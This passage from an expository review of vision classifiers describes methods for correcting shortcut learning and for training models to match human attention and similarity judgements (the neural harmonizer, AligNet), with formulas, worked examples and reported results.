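This objection applies most directly to Right for the Right Reasons and RR-ClArC, which penalise gradients. P-ClArC prevents the later layers from using the chosen direction, but other directions may still encode part of the shortcut. CFKD uses explanations only to choose new training pictures, and the network then learns from those pictures and their labels as usual.

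To check whether a correction has worked, researchers can change the picture and see whether the answer changes. Anders and colleagues express this as

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \lVert f(h(x)) - f(x) \rVert,$$

where $X^-$ is a set of pictures without the shortcut, $h$ adds the shortcut, and $f$ is the classifier's output. For the toy classifier with the threshold, $S$ is 3 although the gradient is 0. A successful correction would bring it to 0. Ross and colleagues' test with random grey squares was a check of this kind, and so was Delzer and Bender's use of groups in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. The improvements they measured are therefore real changes in the networks' answers and not just in their maps.

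A network that stops using one wrong cue may still not learn the right one. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained networks to tell drawings of foxes with triangular heads from drawings of cats with round heads, and tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 100 training drawings, half of each animal, networks trained only on labels were right 62.3% of the time, those trained with Ross and colleagues' penalty 60.6%, and those trained with Tao and Shokri's own method 81.3%. Their method trains the network so that its features for the whole picture resemble those for the useful region alone. With 1,000 training drawings, only a tenth of which showed foxes, their method's advantage disappeared.

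### What people have to recognise

Each method requires a person to understand something different. For P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and the two methods without explanations, someone has to name the shortcut and identify pictures that contain it. SpRAy helps with this, but its automatic groups were rarely usable, so Delzer and Bender had to draw most groups by hand. They already knew the shortcut and doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same groups.

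Marking irrelevant regions takes less technical knowledge but can be a lot of work. In a test with tiny coloured pictures, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples to change which rule a network learned, but 50 were enough when every training step included marked examples.

With CFKD, the teacher only has to say what an edited picture shows, so an expert can correct a classifier without naming the shortcut or even noticing it. In 2023, Bender and colleagues had a person judge three rounds of 100 edited follicles. Afterwards, the edits that changed the classifier's answer removed granulosa cells instead of changing the size. The larger comparison used four edited versions of each training and validation picture, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures for most of the datasets.

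People also have to decide what counts as a shortcut. Follicles grow as they mature, and a rule based on size alone would correctly label 82% of the follicle pictures. Biologists reject that rule because they define a follicle's stage by its cell layers.

The edited pictures can be hard to judge. In one 2023 experiment with faces, the planted shortcut was a slight change in brightness. The correction worked, but it was not always obvious what the edits had changed. When CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender looked through the edited tissue images for the cause. Some seemed to show altered cells and others a different colour cast, but without training in pathology, the researchers could not tell what was wrong.

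## Training vision models to see more as people do

Most methods for correcting a classifier start with a known shortcut, but two research teams tried to bring a whole model closer to human vision without targeting a particular fault. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained models to group pictures as people do. *Nature* published their method, AligNet, in November 2025. Both teams made models agree more with people, but neither tested whether people understood the models' explanations better.

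### How people marked the important regions

Fel and colleagues took their human data from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. One player selects the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and these parts appear on a blank canvas for a partner, who tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 ImageNet pictures, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. ClickMe players may therefore have learned to click on whatever helped the network. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked on it.

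Players mostly chose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, and chose little of the background.

### Accuracy and agreement in 84 networks

The team compared the ClickMe maps with plain gradient maps from 84 networks. They computed a rank correlation for each picture and divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A network that scored 100% would agree with people as much as people agree with one another.

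DenseNet121 agreed with people the most, but it scored only 38%, a correlation of about 0.25 before the division. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to agree less with people. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, the same as BagNet33's, whose accuracy was only 63%.

These scores are low even by a simple standard, the average of all the ClickMe maps. This average is a blob near the centre of the image, where photographers usually put the object. Only 42 of the 84 networks agreed with people better than it did.

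### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues then added people's maps to the training objective, in a method they call the neural harmonizer:

$$L = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\lVert \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\rVert_2 + L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

Here $g$ is the network's gradient map for a picture and $\phi$ is the map from the players. The function $P_i$ blurs a map and shrinks it to the $i$-th of $N$ sizes, so the two maps have to match in outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The term $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

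Suppose a picture has four regions (tag, mane, sky and grass), and the toy horse classifier's gradients for them are (3, 1, 0, 0). If players clicked only on the mane, their map is (0, 1, 0, 0). After standardising and removing negative values, the maps are (1.63, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1.73, 0, 0), and the distance between them is 2.38. Doubling all the gradients would not change this distance, because only their relative sizes matter. The distance falls to 0 if the classifier ignores the tag and uses only the mane. Nobody has to identify the tag as a shortcut, as long as players do not click on it.

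The team trained four networks this way. The agreement of a vision transformer rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. The gain in accuracy may depend on what the network is compared with. *Adversarial alignment* (2023), a follow-up, lists a harmonized ViT-B/16 with an accuracy of 75.7%, the same figure that Muttenthaler and colleagues quote for that design with ordinary training. In the follow-up, the method worked better for some designs than others, with agreement above 70% for small ConvNeXt networks but only about 45% for ResNet-50 and MaxViT.

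A network's gradients can change while it still relies on the same cues, so a separate experiment gives better evidence that the networks' decisions changed. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which between 1% and 100% of the important pixels were visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. They tested the networks on the same pictures. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized vision transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although its training had not included this task. The ordinary vision transformer used the visible parts less efficiently.

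### Results for newer models

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks. Agreement with the ClickMe maps was highest for a ResNet trained to resist pictures altered to fool it, and dropped steeply among more accurate networks. By then, 111 networks matched human accuracy on a relabelled version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it.

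Part of this drop could come from the rectangular patches that Bang and colleagues noticed in the gradient maps of vision transformers. But Linsley and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they used networks to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, a test that needs no attribution maps. Harmonized networks predicted these responses better than ordinary ones. Linsley and Serre also helped develop the harmonizer, so their result is not an independent check.

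### The odd-one-out task

AligNet starts from the odd-one-out task, the same kind of similarity judgement that Colin and colleagues used to compare models. People choose the odd one out of three pictures, which shows which two they consider most alike. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

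A model makes its choice from its features. For each picture it computes a vector, and the similarity $S_{ab}$ of two pictures is the dot product of their vectors. The probability that pictures $a$ and $b$ are the most similar pair among $i$, $j$ and $k$ is

$$q_{ab} = \frac{e^{S_{ab}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}},$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes the three probabilities more equal. The following similarities are invented, with $\tau = 1$:

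| Most similar pair | Odd one out | Ordinary model: similarity | Probability | Human-like model: similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | Starfish | 1 | 24% | 3 | 84% |
| Fox and starfish | Cat | 2 | 67% | 1 | 11% |
| Cat and starfish | Fox | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

For the ordinary model, the three exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing 7.39 by 11.11 gives the 67% for fox and starfish, so the model picks the cat.

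### From human choices to ten million triplets

The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, but only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained models directly on these choices, the models overfitted, and in almost all cases they became worse at learning new classes from one example.

The team therefore built a teacher from SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on pictures with text. They left its weights unchanged and learned a transformation $x' = Wx + b$ of its vectors. They fitted $W$ and $b$ to estimates of how likely people were to choose each pair, so the teacher also learned which triplets people find difficult. Its agreement with people's choices rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with one another, no model can exceed about 66.7%.

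The team then used the teacher to judge ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures. To make the triplets informative, they clustered the pictures by the teacher's vectors and drew two pictures in each triplet from one cluster and the third from another.

Finally, they trained other models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. For one triplet, the error is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \,\log \frac{p}{q},$$

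where $p$ is the teacher's probability for a pair and $q$ is the student's. If the human-like model in the table were the teacher and the ordinary model the student, the error would be 0.81, and it would fall to 0 once the probabilities matched. A further penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that it does not lose what it already knows.

### Agreement with people on Levels

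To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset, Levels, of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. It includes coarse triplets, fine triplets (all three pictures from one category) and boundary triplets (two pictures from one category and one from another). The table gives the share of triplets for which a model chose the same picture as most people, before and after AligNet training.

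| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| One person compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on coarse triplets, where ViT-B had done little better than guessing. The trained models scored higher than a single person on coarse and boundary triplets, but this does not mean that they judge similarity better than people do, because a model that captures the typical view can match the majority more often than one person with individual quirks.

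The models also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) confirmed that AligNet increases agreement with people. The nine AligNet models it tested matched people's choices 57.9% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the original models. Training on human judgements may not be the only way to increase agreement. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained with very coarse labels agreed with the THINGS judgements better than any other network it compared, including DINO and CLIP.

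### Generalisation and robustness

AligNet training also improved performance on ordinary vision tasks. When a simple classifier had to learn new classes from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the models improved on BREEDS, which tests, for example, whether a classifier that has learned "dog" from some breeds recognises others. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify.

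The gain in learning from one example came largely from copying a strong model, and only a small part came from the human judgements. Most of the gain remained when the team repeated the training with a teacher that they had not fitted to human choices. Fitting the teacher added a small but consistent improvement, and it mattered much more for agreement with people. On coarse triplets, ViT-B's agreement with people rose from 56.2% with the unfitted teacher to 67.7% with the fitted one.

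Stronger models also benefited less. SigLIP became slightly worse on corrupted pictures and on drawings and sculptures. For its successor, SigLIP 2, the effect on such unusual pictures was negligible or harmful.

### Where a model looks and how it groups things

The harmonizer changes which parts of a picture affect the model's answer, while AligNet changes which pictures the model treats as similar. Making a model more human-like in one of these ways does not guarantee the other. For example, a model could recognise foxes only by their faces and still treat them as similar to starfish, or it could group foxes with cats and still recognise them by the snow behind them.

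In practice, where a model looks and which images it treats as similar may be loosely connected. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested harmonized networks on two collections of similarity judgements and found them slightly more human-like on average than the original networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test the reverse, whether AligNet changes where a model looks. They also did not plant shortcuts, so their robustness results do not show whether AligNet would stop a classifier from relying on a copyright tag.

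### Whether a more human-like model is easier to explain

Both teams expect their models to be easier to interpret. Fel and colleagues write that more human-like models would resolve problems with interpretability. Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind calls the AligNet models "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable" in *When AI “thinks” like us*, an announcement by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the project.

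In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) considers two possible reasons why attribution maps fail in complex cases such as the fox task. The maps may reveal too little, or the model may reason in a way that people cannot follow. In the second case, a better map would not help and the model would have to change, which is the motivation for training models to see more as people do.

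Neither study tested whether training a model to see more as people do makes its explanations easier to understand. The participants clicked on important regions, sorted pictures into animals and non-animals, chose odd ones out and rated similarity. They did not use an explanation to predict a model's answer, find its mistakes or describe one of its features. Muttenthaler and colleagues show plots in which animals, food and furniture form separate groups after training. These plots make the model's overall organisation easier to see, but they do not explain why it gave one photograph a particular label.

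The best available evidence supports AligNet's approach. Colin and colleagues compared six models and found that coarse similarity correlated with readable features, but found no such correlation for reliance on the same regions as people. This evidence is only correlational, and AligNet was not among the models. Giving people the same clicking task with a model before and after AligNet training would directly test whether the training makes features more readable.

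Harmonizing also makes heatmaps less useful for finding shortcuts. Because the training makes heatmaps more like people's markings, a sensible-looking heatmap is weaker evidence that the network uses sensible cues.

### Valid cues that people do not use

A network may use valid cues that people do not, and training it to resemble people could suppress them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that such cues could explain the trade-off they found, since the most accurate networks may have become better than people at the task. They consider it equally likely that the networks exploit shortcuts in ImageNet. ImageNet's labels contain errors, so higher accuracy on it does not show which explanation is right. Linsley and colleagues give examples of vision transformers that rely on watermarks and backgrounds, which supports the shortcut explanation for some pictures. They also think that unfamiliar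 strategies may be highly valuable in biomedical image analysis.

The harmonizer does not distinguish between these cases. Players click on neither a copyright tag nor a faint texture that they cannot see, so the training objective discourages the network from using either. This does little harm when the aim is to recognise shovels. But in medicine, a biopsy can show that a network was right and the doctors were wrong, so training on doctors' markings could teach the network to repeat their mistakes.

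AligNet can make differences between pictures less prominent, although it does not forbid the use of any cue. The team looked for pairs of pictures from the same category that the students of the fitted and unfitted teachers treated most differently. The unfitted version kept some pairs apart, perhaps because one picture was in black and white or pixelated, while the fitted version placed them close together. When 49 people rated the similarity of such pairs, all of them agreed more with the fitted version. However, the team had told them to ignore superficial visual features. Ignoring such features is right for recognising a red panda, but a classifier of tissue slides may need small differences in colour and texture.

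Evidence that this kind of training lowers accuracy is limited. AligNet training did not improve accuracy in eight of the 40 tests with one example per class. In a related approach, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) trained a small vision transformer further on brain recordings. The model's agreement with the recordings rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its task accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Losses like these could mean that a model stopped using valid cues, or that it stopped using shortcuts that worked on the test pictures.

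Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions and may differ between cultures, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable. To measure what training a model to agree with people suppresses, researchers would need a task whose correct answers do not depend on what people can see. They could train classifiers on biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, some with doctors' markings and some without, and compare them on patients from other hospitals.
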